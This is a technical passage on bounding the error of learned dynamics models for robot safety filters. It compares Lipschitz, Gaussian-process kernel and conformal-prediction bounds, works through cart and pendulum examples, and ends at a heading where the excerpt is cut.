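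The alternative is to accept a larger ρ. On a region 2 units wide in each of six dimensions, a million grid points means ten per axis, which gives a ρ of about 0.24. If both Lipschitz constants equal 2, the error bound is then almost 1. For the cart on the belt, any bound above 0.5 made the robust condition impossible to satisfy at the edge.

Zhou and colleagues tested only low-dimensional systems, which they attribute mainly to the limits of shallow networks and of their verification software. They hope to reach six dimensions with deeper networks. A deeper network may fit better, but it does not reduce the number of samples that the bound needs. That number is already large in their example of a unicycle following a path, where z has two state components and one input, and the reported ρ is 0.0001. A grid that fine over their region would have about 10¹³ points, more than a million times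 as many as in the oscillator example. They do not give the size of the unicycle dataset, and it seems doubtful that 0.0001 is its largest gap.

Covering a smaller set also reduces the number of samples needed. If the controller κ is fixed, only the pairs (x, κ(x)) occur, so d falls to the number of state variables. The samples must then lie near those pairs, and they are no longer useful if training changes the controller. In *Learning Robust Hybrid Control Barrier Functions for Uncertain Systems*, Robey, Lindemann and colleagues (2021) instead restrict the region of states. They learn a barrier function from recorded expert runs of a system such as a walking robot, and require its safe set to lie within small balls around the recorded states. This keeps the number of samples manageable but limits the system to behavior close to the expert's.

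### Tighter bounds from the same samples

The nearest-sample bound adds K_f and K_f̂ as if the true dynamics and the model always changed in opposite directions. If the model is any good, they mostly change together. Let K_ε be a Lipschitz constant of the residual itself. Then

‖ε(z)‖ ≤ ‖ε(z_i)‖ + K_ε ‖z − z_i‖

for every sample z_i, and one can use whichever sample gives the smallest value. For f = 2x + 0.1 sin x and f̂ = 2x, the residual has K_ε = 0.1. With the same ρ and η as before, the bound is 0.006, against 0.046 from adding the separate constants.

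The residual's Lipschitz constant K_ε can be large even when the network fits the samples closely, because the network can oscillate between them. If the pendulum network of Zhou and colleagues actually changes at a rate of 634 somewhere, K_ε is at least 600.

The bound above also discards the sign of each residual. Suppose K_ε = 2 in one dimension, and the measured residual is 0 at x = 0 and 0.15 at x = 0.1. At the midpoint, x = 0.05, the measurement at 0 limits the residual to between −0.1 and 0.1, and the measurement at 0.1 limits it to between 0.05 and 0.25. Together, they limit it to between 0.05 and 0.1. Adding 0.075 to the model at that point leaves an error of at most 0.025, whereas the bound above, the largest sampled residual plus the distance term, gives 0.25.

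On a graph, each measurement confines the function to a double cone with its tip at the measurement, and the function must stay inside all the cones at once. With N samples, a component of the residual lies between

floor(z) = the largest value of ε_i − K_ε‖z − z_i‖ over i = 1, …, N

ceiling(z) = the smallest value of ε_i + K_ε‖z − z_i‖ over i = 1, …, N

The prediction is the midpoint between the upper and lower bounds, and the error bound is half the gap between them. This method goes by several names, including Lipschitz interpolation and nonlinear set membership. Calliess (2017) uses a generalisation called kinky inference in *Lazily Adapted Constant Kinky Inference for Nonparametric Regression and Model-Reference Adaptive Control*, and notes that with the best possible constant, no method can give tighter bounds without further assumptions. Since the method treats each output component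 separately, the uncertainty set is a box, and the box margin from the previous section applies.

Calliess also proposes estimating the Lipschitz constant from the data as they arrive. In simulations of a fighter aircraft's rolling motion, his controller tracked its target better than controllers based on Gaussian processes and neural networks. This supports the predictions but not the error bounds, which hold only if the estimate is at least as large as the true constant.

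Intersecting cones does not remove the covering problem. If all the measurements near z are equal, the error bound at z is still K_ε times the distance to the nearest one. The exponent d stays the same, and only the constant factor improves.

Constants that hold only near z can improve that factor further. The pendulum's angular acceleration contains the term 19.6 sin θ, which changes quickly with θ when the pendulum is upright and hardly at all when it is horizontal. The constants also differ by direction, since the acceleration changes by at most 26.7 per unit of torque, 19.6 per radian and 2.7 per radian per second. Samples can therefore be spaced about ten times farther apart in angular speed than in torque for the same contribution to the bound.

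### Sets of models that agree with the data

For control-affine dynamics there is no need to cover the inputs, because the input enters linearly. Write the error as ε(x, u) = ε₀(x) + G(x)u, where ε₀ is the error in f₀ and G is the error in g, with Lipschitz constants K₀ and K_G. Taylor, Dorobantu and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Data-Driven Control Synthesis for Nonlinear Systems with Actuation Uncertainty*, ask what a sample (x_i, u_i) with residual ε_i implies at another state x. If the input had been the same u_i, the error could have changed only because the state changed, so

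‖ε₀(x) + G(x)u_i − ε_i‖ ≤ (K₀ + K_G‖u_i‖) ‖x − x_i‖

Each sample therefore gives a convex set of possible pairs (ε₀, G) at x. The true pair lies in the intersection of these sets, and the filter's condition must hold for every pair in that intersection.

The earlier system ẋ = −(1 + x)u, with model ẋ = u and safe set x ≥ 0, shows the benefit. Data gathered under the single input −0.3 led the earlier filter to allow an unsafe input at x = 0. The true constants are K₀ = 0 and K_G = 1. A sample at x = 0 with u = −0.3 has residual 0.6, so ε₀ − 0.3G = 0.6 there. Infinitely many pairs (ε₀, G) satisfy this equation, and all of them predict ẋ = 0.3 when u = −0.3. For any other input, some pair predicts motion out of the safe set. A filter that accounts for every such pair therefore allows only u = −0.3 at x = 0.

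A second sample, at x = 0.1 with u = 0.3, has a residual of −0.63. The two samples confine G at x = 0 to between −2.1 and −2.0, and ε₀ to between −0.03 and 0. The filter then allows every input below about −0.027. With perfect knowledge, it would allow every input up to 0.

Taylor and colleagues prove that the intersection is bounded at every state if the data contain m + 1 samples whose vectors (u_i, 1) are linearly independent, where m is the number of inputs. For a single motor, two different inputs are enough. The intersection can still be very large far from the data. For a drone that moves in a vertical plane, with six state variables and two inputs, the method needs three inputs at each point of a six-dimensional grid instead of a full eight-dimensional grid. This reduces the number of samples by a factor of more than 60,000, but more than 10¹⁴ are still needed at ρ = 0.01. The theory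 assumes unlimited inputs and known constants for ε₀ and G.

### Bounding the network's own Lipschitz constant

The engineer knows f̂ completely, unlike f, but computing K_f̂ exactly is still NP-hard (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022, *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks*), so in practice one computes an upper bound.

Let f̂(z) = W₂σ(W₁z + b) be a network with one hidden layer, where σ acts on each neuron separately and has slope between 0 and 1, as tanh and ReLU do. Each layer stretches a change in its input by at most the norm of its weight matrix, so K_f̂ ≤ ‖W₂‖ ‖W₁‖. This bound takes little compute, but it can be much too large when W₁ and W₂ stretch different directions most. If W₁ is diagonal with entries 3 and 0.1, and W₂ is diagonal with entries 0.1 and 3, the bound is 9, while the network's constant is at most 0.3.

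LipSDP, the method of *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), considers the layers together. Compare two inputs that differ by Δz. Let Δw = W₁Δz be the resulting change in the inputs to the hidden neurons and Δv the change in their outputs. Because of the slope limits, each neuron i satisfies

Δv_i (Δw_i − Δv_i) ≥ 0

Suppose one can find weights λ_i ≥ 0 and a number t such that, for all Δz and Δv,

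t‖Δz‖² − ‖W₂Δv‖² ≥ 2 Σ λ_i Δv_i (Δw_i − Δv_i)

The right-hand side is never negative for the actual network, so ‖W₂Δv‖ ≤ √t ‖Δz‖ and √t is a Lipschitz constant. The inequality is equivalent to a certain matrix having no negative eigenvalues. Finding the smallest t is therefore a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem that solvers handle reliably if it is not too large.

For wide or deep networks, the matrix constraint is often too large to solve. The network can be cut into blocks of layers and the bounds for each block multiplied together, but this makes the overall bound somewhat looser. Xue and colleagues instead split the constraint into an equivalent collection of smaller ones, which leaves the bound unchanged. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) still rates methods of this family as much less scalable than the product of norms. Learned models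 of small robots often have only a few hundred neurons, so size is less of a problem here than in image recognition.

LipSDP-Network, the most accurate of the three variants in the 2019 paper, gives a result that is not guaranteed to be an upper bound. It adds constraints that couple pairs of neurons, requiring the difference between their output changes to lie between zero and the difference between their input changes. This constraint can be violated. Suppose both inputs rise by 1, and one neuron passes on the full change while the other is in a flat part of σ and passes on nothing. The input changes then differ by 0, but the output changes differ by 1. Zhou and colleagues used this variant to obtain the value 633.8. They also checked their Lyapunov functions against the true equations and found them valid, but that check is not available for an unknown system. Using one weight λ_i per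 neuron, as above, avoids the problem.

Training can also keep the constant small from the start. Zhou and colleagues prove that some network can approximate f arbitrarily closely with a Lipschitz constant only slightly larger than that of f, so the factor of 19 in the pendulum example is not inherent in using networks. *Formally Verified Neural Lyapunov Function for Incremental Input-to-State Stability of Unknown Systems* (Basu, Dey and Jagtap, 2025) puts the LipSDP matrix into the training loss to penalise constants above a chosen limit. It applies this penalty to the Lyapunov function, but the same penalty would work for a dynamics model.

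### Extrapolating the condition instead of the error

Some recent work uses Lipschitz constants without learning a dynamics model. *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (2025) computes a barrier function and its safe set directly from recorded transitions, using a known Lipschitz constant of the system to reason about the states between the recorded ones. Basu and colleagues check their Lyapunov conditions at sampled points. If the conditions hold at every sample by a margin of at least the covering radius times a combined Lipschitz constant, they hold everywhere.

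This avoids the separate constant K_f̂, but it still needs enough samples to cover the domain, and the problem near the target reappears in another form. The property that Basu and colleagues certify implies that two trajectories under the same inputs approach each other. Their function V depends on two states and must lie between two increasing functions of the distance between them, so V is zero when the states coincide. The sampled conditions, as written, include each state paired with itself, so the required slack can never be positive. The test can pass only if one leaves out pairs of states that are very close together.

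*Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) applies the same idea to the amount by which a Lyapunov condition fails. Its bound has one term that shrinks with the square root of the number of samples and another equal to a Lipschitz constant times the covering radius.

### Noisy measurements

The results above assume that f(z_i) is known exactly at each sample. If each measurement may be wrong by up to w, the cones widen by w on both sides, and the nearest-sample bound becomes (K_f + K_f̂)ρ + η + w, where η is now the largest measured residual. Because w must be a hard limit, this type of bound does not directly cover Gaussian noise, which is unbounded.

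For continuous-time models, w is often large, because few robots have sensors that measure ẋ. Suppose a sensor gives the position of a cart to within one millimetre. Dividing the difference between two readings 0.01 seconds apart by the elapsed time can give a velocity that is wrong by 0.2 metres per second. Readings further apart reduce this error but blur any change of velocity in between. If the position error is at most p, the acceleration is at most a and the readings are τ seconds apart, the total error is at most

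2p/τ + aτ/2

With p = 0.001 and a = 1, even the best choice, τ ≈ 0.063, gives an error bound of 0.063. That is larger than the total bound of 0.045 in the earlier noise-free example.

*Neural Barriers* derives a bound of the same form for its learned residual dynamics. It starts from a bound q that holds, with a chosen probability, on the error in two successive predicted states. Over one unit of time, the error in the learned residual is then at most L/2 + (K + 2)q, where K is the Lipschitz constant of the learned residual and L limits how fast its error can change. The L/2 term remains even if the predicted states are perfect.

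### Bounds from physics

Knowing the form of the equations can make covering unnecessary. Suppose a cart's mass is between 9 and 11 kilograms and the model uses 10. For a force F, the model's acceleration is then wrong by at most F/90, or 0.22 metres per second squared for a force of 20 newtons. The bound needs no samples, holds at every speed and position, and is zero when the motor is off.

Daş and colleagues build on this kind of knowledge for the drone described earlier. They assume a range for each unknown constant, and suggest taking the ranges from system identification, design specifications or physical limits. Starting the estimate of each constant in the middle of its range makes the initial error limit as small as possible. With the estimator they analyse, the limit on constant i then shrinks by the factor

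exp(−k_i ∫χ² dt)

where k_i is a gain and χ is the determinant of a matrix built from the flight data. The determinant is zero whenever the data cannot tell the constants apart. A drone that hovers without moving, for example, learns little about its drag, and the limits stay where they are. The formula treats the measurements as exact, so sensor noise would need an extra term.

A range for the mass does not account for a bent propeller or a gust of wind. An engineer can allow for these effects by using physical ranges for the known terms and a Lipschitz bound for the remainder, which often depends on fewer variables than the full dynamics. If the remainder depends only on the drone's two velocity components, the samples need to cover two dimensions instead of eight.

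## Bounding the model error with Gaussian processes and kernel regression

A Lipschitz constant limits only how steep the unknown function can be. Gaussian process (GP) regression makes stronger assumptions about the function's smoothness, which allow it to interpolate more accurately between measurements, average out random noise, and produce an error bound r(x) that is small near the data and larger farther away.

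To keep the formulas short, let f have a single output for now, and let x stand for everything it depends on. The data are N measurements y_i = f(x_i) + v_i, where v_i is noise.

### The posterior mean and variance

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Its kernel k(x, x′) is the covariance between f(x) and f(x′). A common choice is the squared exponential kernel,

k(x, x′) = a² exp(−‖x − x′‖²/ℓ²)

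where a is the typical size of f before any data arrive, and ℓ is the distance over which f changes noticeably. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation s, the measurements and f(x) are jointly Gaussian. Scampicchio, Arcari and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control*, use Bayes' rule to derive the distribution of f(x) given the data. Let K be the matrix of kernel values between the measured points and k(x) the vector of kernel values between those points and x. The distribution is Gaussian, with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x):

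ω(x) = (K + s²I)⁻¹ k(x)

μ(x) = ω(x)ᵀy

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀω(x)

The prediction μ is a sum of the measurements weighted by ω(x). It serves as the learned model f̂ or as a correction to a physics model. The model error is ε = f − μ.

In the cart example, suppose the belt's speed depends on position, and let f(x) be the amount by which the speed at x exceeds 0.5 metres per second. Take a = 0.1, ℓ = 1 and s = 0.01, and suppose the engineer has two readings, f ≈ 0.05 at x = 0 and f ≈ 0.10 at x = 0.8. At the right-hand edge, x = 1, the weights on these readings are −0.18 and 1.05, so μ = 0.096 and σ = 0.025. At the left-hand edge, x = −1, μ is 0.003 and σ is 0.091, slightly below the prior value of 0.1.

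The standard deviation σ depends on where the measurements are but not on their values, so a surprising reading does not widen it. Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2021), in *Uniform Error and Posterior Variance Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, bound it using only the number n of measurements within a distance ρ of x. For kernels that decrease with distance,

σ²(x) ≤ k(0) − k(ρ)² / (k(0) + s²/n)

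where k(ρ) is the kernel value at distance ρ. On the belt, ten readings within 0.1 metres give σ ≤ 0.0144. Infinitely many readings at that distance would only reduce this to 0.0141, so getting any lower requires readings closer to x.

### At one point, at every point, at all times

The statement "f(x) lies within 2σ(x) of μ(x) with probability 95%" applies to a single x chosen in advance. The filter of Kumar and colleagues relies on this kind of guarantee, which is much weaker over a whole run, just as a per-step guarantee is. The filter also makes the problem worse because it allows inputs for which μ predicts safe motion, including some for which μ is wrong in the dangerous direction.

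A certificate needs a confidence tube, which holds everywhere at once:

P( |f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ r(x) for every x in the region ) ≥ 1 − δ

When this event occurs, the error bound holds wherever the controller takes the system within the region. This rules out the failure in Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues' example, where the filter drove the system to inputs at which the bound no longer held.

When a robot keeps learning, μ and r change with each measurement, and a tube that holds with probability 99% for one data set may fail for the next. The robot therefore needs a tube valid at all times, meaning one that satisfies the inequality for every x and every N simultaneously. The engineer can then also intersect all the tubes so far, so the uncertainty never grows.

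### Assuming a bounded RKHS norm

No finite data set limits f between the measurements without an assumption about f. One option is to treat f as a fixed function in the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) of the kernel. Jang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Learning-Based Output Feedback Control of Nonlinear Systems with Verifiable Guarantees*, describe this space as the set of all finite or infinite sums of kernel functions whose norm is finite:

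f = Σ α_i k(·, x_i), with ‖f‖² = Σ_i Σ_j α_i α_j k(x_i, x_j)

The assumption is that ‖f‖ ≤ B for a known number B. The norm measures both size and roughness. On the belt, the smallest possible norm is 2.0 for a function that equals 0.2 at two positions 0.2 metres apart, and 14.3 for a function that equals 0.2 at one position and −0.2 at the other. B = 5 therefore rules out the second case. A later section discusses whether anyone can know B.

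A bound on the norm implies a Lipschitz constant, about 0.71 on the belt when B = 5, and also limits curvature. At x = 0.4, halfway between the two readings, intersecting cones of slope 0.71 as in the previous section gives an error bound of 0.26 if noise is ignored. The norm bound gives 0.11 under the same conditions.

The reproducing kernel Hilbert space of a squared exponential kernel contains only analytic functions, as Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2019) point out in *Uniform Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression with Application to Safe Control*, although Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2024) write in *Learning-based Parameterized Barrier Function for Safety-Critical Control of Unknown Systems* that it includes all continuous functions. Functions in the space can approximate a belt speed with a sharp corner as closely as one likes, but their norms grow without limit as the approximation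 improves, so no norm bound B is correct for that belt. Rougher kernels allow functions with corners.

Srinivas and co-authors (2010) derived a tube from this assumption, and Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017) and Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021) tightened it. Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues (2026), in *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise*, consider a bound from Abbasi-Yadkori's 2013 doctoral thesis tighter than the main bounds in all three. It has the form

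r(x) = [ B + (R/s) √( ln det(I + K/s²) + 2 ln(1/δ) ) ] σ(x)

Here the noise is sub-Gaussian with parameter R, meaning its tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation R. The determinant grows with every measurement, and most when the measurement is informative. Half its logarithm is called the information gain. Chowdhury and Gopalan use the largest gain that any N measurements could produce, which is harder to compute. The tube still narrows with more data as long as σ(x) shrinks faster than the factor in brackets grows.

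With R = 0.01, δ = 0.01 and B = 5, the factor on the belt is 9.3, which gives r = 0.23 at the right-hand edge. The bound holds at all times, even if the robot chooses each measurement based on earlier ones.

### Assuming a random draw from the GP

Lederer and colleagues' 2019 paper instead takes the GP literally, and assumes that f is a random draw from the prior. At any one point, f(x) − μ(x) is then Gaussian with standard deviation σ(x). To cover a whole region, they place a grid with spacing τ over it, apply the Gaussian tail bound at each of its M points, and use Lipschitz constants to fill the gaps:

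r(x) = √β σ(x) + (L_μ + L_f) τ + √β ω_σ(τ), with β = 2 ln(M/δ)

L_μ and L_f are Lipschitz constants of μ and f, and ω_σ(τ) is the most that σ can change over a distance τ. The error bound does not involve a norm bound or information gain. L_μ and ω_σ can grow with N, but reducing the grid spacing τ compensates for this and increases β only logarithmically.

This grid exists only in the proof and needs no data. In the Lipschitz bounds of the previous section, K_f multiplied the distance to the nearest measurement, so a large constant made the bound loose, but here the constant multiplies τ. Lederer and colleagues also derive a value of L_f that holds with high probability for a random draw. For the belt, L_f is 8.7, about 60 times the typical slope of such a draw, but with τ = 10⁻⁵ it adds less than 0.0001 to the tube.

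At the right-hand edge, the tube that covers the whole belt with a total failure probability of 1% has r = 0.15. A 99% interval for that position alone would have r = 0.064, so covering the whole belt widens the bound by a factor of 2.4. The theorem covers one fixed data set, so a robot that retrains its model must divide δ among the data sets it will use.

The two assumptions are incompatible. A GP's posterior mean lies in the RKHS of its kernel, but Scampicchio and colleagues note that random draws from the GP fall outside it with probability one. A typical draw therefore has an infinite RKHS norm and satisfies no bound B.

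The failure probability δ also means different things under the two assumptions. Under the norm assumption, f is fixed and δ is taken over the noise alone, so the guarantee holds for every belt with ‖f‖ ≤ B. Under the GP assumption, δ is also averaged over belts drawn from the prior, so an unusual belt may violate the tube with probability much higher than δ. Which assumption is easier to defend depends on the application. A factory with a thousand similar belts could check a prior against them, but someone with a single robot has no such population.

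### Noise with a hard limit

If every measurement error is at most w, no probability is necessary. Zhang and colleagues use such a deterministic bound, with s = w:

r(x) = √( B² + N − yᵀ(K + w²I)⁻¹y ) σ(x)

The reason is short. Regression with s = w minimises

J(g) = ‖g‖² + Σ (y_i − g(x_i))²/w²

over all functions g. The true function satisfies J(f) ≤ B² + N, because each of the N squared errors is at most w². The minimum, reached at μ, is yᵀ(K + w²I)⁻¹y. Since J is quadratic, the difference between these two numbers limits how far f can be from μ, and σ(x) converts that distance into an error at x.

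With w = 0.01 and B = 5, the deterministic bound from the two readings on the belt is r = 0.13 at the right-hand edge, much tighter than the 0.23 from Abbasi-Yadkori's bound. This advantage disappears as data accumulate. With a thousand readings at the same position and errors typically around w/5, the deterministic bound there stays near 0.010. It cannot average the noise away, because every reading might be too high by the same amount. If the errors are independent and average zero, Teutsch and colleagues' bound gives about 0.002.

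Maddalena et al. (2021) gave other closed-form bounds for bounded noise. Scharnhorst et al. (2022) use convex optimisation to compute the largest and smallest values at x among all functions with norm at most B that pass within w of every measurement, which is the kernel version of intersecting cones.

A single measurement can be worked out by hand. Let c be the correlation between the values of f at the measured point and at x, and suppose the measured value is f(x₁) = q. The largest possible value of f(x) is then

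cq + √(a²B² − q²) √(1 − c²)

The reading at x = 0.8 puts q between 0.09 and 0.11, and c = 0.96. For B = 5, the excess speed at the right-hand edge lies between −0.05 and 0.24. A large measured value leaves less of the norm for variation elsewhere, and the closed-form σ(x) does not account for this. Lahr and co-authors (2025) limit the total energy of the noise, which suits cases where a few errors are large and most are small.

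### Separating missing data from noise

At the left-hand edge, Abbasi-Yadkori's bound is 0.85 for B = 5. This is looser than the bound available without any data, because a norm of at most 5 limits |f| to 0.5 everywhere and μ is almost zero there, so the error is at most about 0.5. The noise term multiplies σ(x), which is largest far from the measurements, even though noise in those measurements hardly affects μ(x) there.

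Teutsch and colleagues avoid this by splitting the error:

f(x) − μ(x) = [ f(x) − Σ ω_i(x) f(x_i) ] − Σ ω_i(x) v_i

The bracket is the error that would remain with perfect measurements. In the RKHS, evaluating f at x is the same as taking its inner product with k(·, x). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then bounds the bracket by B times the distance between k(·, x) and Σ ω_i k(·, x_i), and that distance is

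σ̃(x) = √( σ²(x) − s²‖ω(x)‖² )

This exploration term shrinks only when the data cover the region around x. The second part is a weighted sum of the noise, and its size depends on the weights. Together they give

r(x) = B σ̃(x) + noise term + Δ

where Δ is a small grid term.

At a fixed x, the weights are fixed numbers, so standard inequalities for sums of random variables apply. To cover the whole region, Teutsch and colleagues use a grid of Z points with spacing ζ, as Lederer and colleagues do. Let β = √(2 ln(4pZ/δ)), where p is 1 for a single data set and π²N²/6 for a tube that holds at all times. The noise terms are as follows, where ω_max is the largest weight in absolute value.

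| Noise | What the engineer must know | Noise term |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-Gaussian | R | βR‖ω‖ |
| Bounded | limit w, standard deviation at most v | the smaller of βw‖ω‖ and βv‖ω‖ + (β²/3) w ω_max |
| Sub-exponential (tails like an exponential distribution) | scale ν, tail parameter α | the larger of βν‖ω‖ and β²α ω_max |
| Finite variance only | standard deviation at most v | √(2pZ/δ) v‖ω‖ |

Knowing the variance of bounded noise tightens the error bound when many measurements share the weight. Suppose 100 measurements have weight 0.01 each, β = 5.5, and the noise has magnitude at most w and standard deviation w/5. The bound that uses only w is 0.55w, and the one that also uses the variance is 0.21w.

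If the noise has only a finite variance, the factor grows with √Z instead of √(ln Z). On the belt, this makes the tube wider than 0.9 metres per second for any choice of grid. Teutsch and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest either replacing the tube with a guarantee at single points or discarding very large measurements. Discarding them restores the logarithmic growth but requires a limit on the typical size of the measured values, and therefore some prior knowledge of f.

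Their result for correlated noise is useful for robots that estimate velocity by differencing positions. In the sum of consecutive differences, every position error except the first and last cancels, so with equal weights on N readings, the noise in μ falls as 1/N instead of 1/√N. For sub-Gaussian noise, the bound accounts for this by replacing R‖ω‖ with √(ωᵀCω), where C describes the correlations. With 100 equally weighted readings, the noise term is ten times smaller.

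The grid term for sub-Gaussian noise is

Δ = βR √(Lζ/(2s²)) + √(2 ln(4pN/δ)) R N L ζ/s²

where L is the Lipschitz constant of the kernel. The published version lacks the final division by s², because the proof assumes that the singular values of (K + s²I)⁻¹ are at most 1. They can be as large as 1/s². Adding the factor repairs the proof and matters little in practice, since the engineer can choose a finer grid and Z appears only inside a logarithm.

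A more important restriction is that the proof of Teutsch and colleagues' bound treats the measured points x_i as fixed in advance. If a robot uses noisy measurements to decide where to go next, the weights depend on the noise and the proof no longer applies. Abbasi-Yadkori's bound allows measured points to be chosen this way. Teutsch and colleagues' bound therefore suits a model trained once on planned experiments better than one that learns while the filter runs, even with p = π²N²/6.

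### Two values of B on the belt

If R = s = 0.01, δ = 0.01, p = 1 and ζ = 10⁻⁴, then Z = 10,001, β = 5.51 and Δ = 0.004. The two readings give the following tubes, in metres per second.

| Position | μ | σ̃ | Noise term | r for B = 5 | r for B = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.003 | 0.091 | 0.028 | 0.49 | 1.86 |
| 0.4 | 0.083 | 0.022 | 0.043 | 0.16 | 0.49 |
| 0.8 | 0.099 | 0.001 | 0.054 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
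| 1 | 0.096 | 0.022 | 0.059 | 0.18 | 0.51 |

At x = 0.8, where there is a reading, quadrupling B hardly matters. Everywhere else the tube is about three to four times wider.

The robust barrier condition at the right-hand edge requires u ≤ −0.5 − μ − r. For B = 5 that is u ≤ −0.77, which the motor can deliver. For B = 20 it is u ≤ −1.11, which is beyond the motor's limit of 1, so the filter has no solution. The condition at the left-hand edge fails too, because r exceeds 1.5.

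Shrinking the safe interval can help here because r is smaller near the readings, whereas it could not with a constant error bound. For B = 20, every position from −0.6 to 0.8 still has an input that satisfies the robust condition. The engineer could recover the right-hand edge with only one more reading there, which would reduce r to about 0.12.

Making the error bound hold at all times would loosen it only a little. With the same grid, β at the thousandth measurement would rise from 5.5 to 7.7, which would increase the noise term by 40% and leave the exploration term unchanged.

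### From the tube to the robust condition

A system with n state variables needs one GP for each unknown component of the dynamics. Components known from physics, such as the rate of change of position being velocity, need none. Each GP has its own kernel, norm bound B_i and tube r_i(x). If each tube fails with probability at most δ/n, then by the union bound all of them hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. For six outputs and δ = 0.01, using δ/n instead of δ raises β from 5.5 to 5.8.

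The uncertainty set at x is then a box with half-widths r_i(x), and the robust barrier condition uses the box margin:

⟨∇h(x), f̂(x, u)⟩ + γh(x) ≥ Σ_i r_i(x) |∂h/∂x_i|

Zhang and colleagues combine the component bounds r_i into one bound on the length of the error vector, √(Σ r_i²). This replaces the box of possible errors with the larger ball that contains it. Their bound is deterministic, so they don't have to divide a failure probability δ among the components.

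More data narrow the tube but can make the filter too slow, because it needs r(x) at every control step. Zhang and colleagues point out that the computation needed for μ grows linearly with the number of measurements, and that for σ grows quadratically. Computing one σ takes about a million multiplications with 1,000 measurements and ten billion with 100,000.

Lyapunov conditions require r to vanish at the target, as shown earlier. If physics guarantees that the model is exact at the target x = 0, replacing k(x, x′) with (xᵀx′) k(x, x′) builds this knowledge into the kernel. Every function in the RKHS is then zero at the target, and σ(x) is at most a‖x‖. Abbasi-Yadkori's bound is a constant times σ(x), so it shrinks to zero in proportion to the distance from the target. The grid term Δ in Teutsch and colleagues' bound does not vanish, so with that bound the Lyapunov condition still fails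 close to the target.

### Separate kernels for drift and input gain

A squared exponential kernel over state and input together ignores the control-affine structure f(x, u) = f₀(x) + g(x)u. Its posterior mean is nonlinear in u, so the filter's constraint stops being convex, and the data must cover the inputs as well as the states. Giving the drift f₀ and the input gain g their own kernels solves both problems. For one input, the combined kernel is

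k((x, u), (x′, u′)) = k₀(x, x′) + u u′ k₁(x, x′)

The posterior mean is then μ₀(x) + μ₁(x)u, which is linear in the input u. The variance σ² is quadratic in u, so the margin is no longer linear and the filter must solve a cone program, covered in a later section. If ‖f₀‖ ≤ B₀ and ‖g‖ ≤ B₁, the combined function has norm at most √(B₀² + B₁²).

The earlier system ẋ = −(1 + x)u, with model ẋ = u and safe set x ≥ 0, shows how the tube handles untested inputs. The residual is −(2 + x)u, which at x = 0 equals −2u. Suppose the data contain many accurate measurements at x = 0, all with u = −0.3, and that k₀ = k₁ = 1 there. The residual in these data is 0.6, and the posterior at x = 0 is

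μ = 0.55 − 0.17u, σ = |u + 0.3|/1.04

The tube has zero width at the tested input and widens linearly away from it. The true norm at this state is 2. With B = 2, the robust condition at x = 0 allows inputs from −0.41 to −0.02, which excludes u = 0.5, the unsafe input that the earlier fit allowed. With B = 4, it allows only inputs between −0.36 and −0.20.

Without a limit on the gain, the Lipschitz method allowed only u = −0.3 on the same data. The difference comes from the bound B, which rules out very large gains. Measurements at a second input value would make the choice of B matter much less.

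## Bounding the model error with conformal prediction

The Lipschitz and kernel bounds each require the engineer to know a constant of the true dynamics, K_f or B. Conformal prediction needs neither. It turns the model's errors on recorded runs into a bound on the error in a new run, as long as the new run comes from the same distribution as the recorded ones. That condition is easy to meet while the controller stays the same, but adding a filter that uses the bound changes the controller and can therefore change the distribution.

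### One score per run

Fix a controller, the duration T of a run and a distribution of starting states. After training the model on other data, the engineer makes n calibration runs and gives each one a score, the largest model error along the run:

s = largest value of ‖ε(x(t), u(t))‖ over 0 ≤ t ≤ T

The error bound r is the k-th smallest of the n scores, with

k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉

where ⌈·⌉ means rounding up. This version is called split conformal prediction, because it splits the data into a training part and a calibration part. The proof only involves counting. If the new run is independent of the others and comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 scores. It ranks k-th or lower with probability at least k/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − α, and its score is then at most r.

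For n = 200 and α = 0.1, (1 − α)(n + 1) is 180.9, so k = 181 and r is the twentieth-largest score. The model error stays below r throughout a new run with probability at least 181/201, or just over 90%.

The number of runs needed does not depend on the number of state variables. Two hundred runs are enough for a pendulum and for a drone, whereas the nearest-sample bound needed more than 10¹⁹ samples in eight dimensions. Smaller values of α require more runs, because the rule gives no finite bound when k is larger than n. A bound with α = 0.1 needs at least 9 runs, and one with α = 0.001 needs at least 999.

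Each run gives only one score, because neighbouring residuals in the same run are nearly identical. Two hundred five-second runs with 50 measurements per second therefore give 200 scores from 50,000 residuals. But the guarantee then covers a whole run, which is much stronger than a guarantee for each control step.

The error could peak between sensor samples, so Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues add LΔt to the largest recorded error, where Δt is the sampling interval and L limits how fast the error can change along a run. With L = 2 and Δt = 0.02, this adds 0.04. The bound therefore depends on a Lipschitz constant again, but sampling faster reduces its contribution. Noise in the measured ẋ needs separate treatment.

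### Confidence in one particular calibration set

The 90% above is an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected. For a fixed set, the fraction of new runs that the resulting bound covers follows a beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k (Hsu and Tsukamoto, 2025, *Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control*). For n = 200 and k = 181, this distribution has mean 0.90 and standard deviation 0.02, and about 47% of calibration sets give a bound that covers fewer than 90% of new runs.

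An engineer who has only one calibration set may want confidence 1 − δ that it is a good one. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues get this by taking a higher-ranked score:

ᾱ = α − √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), k = ⌈(1 − ᾱ)n⌉

With δ = 0.1, ᾱ is 0.024 and k is 196, so r is now the fifth-largest of the 200 scores. The formula is simple but loose, and gives no bound with fewer than 116 runs. Using the beta distribution directly gives k = 186 for the same confidence, and 22 runs are enough for a bound if r is the largest score.

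### Using the bound as a margin

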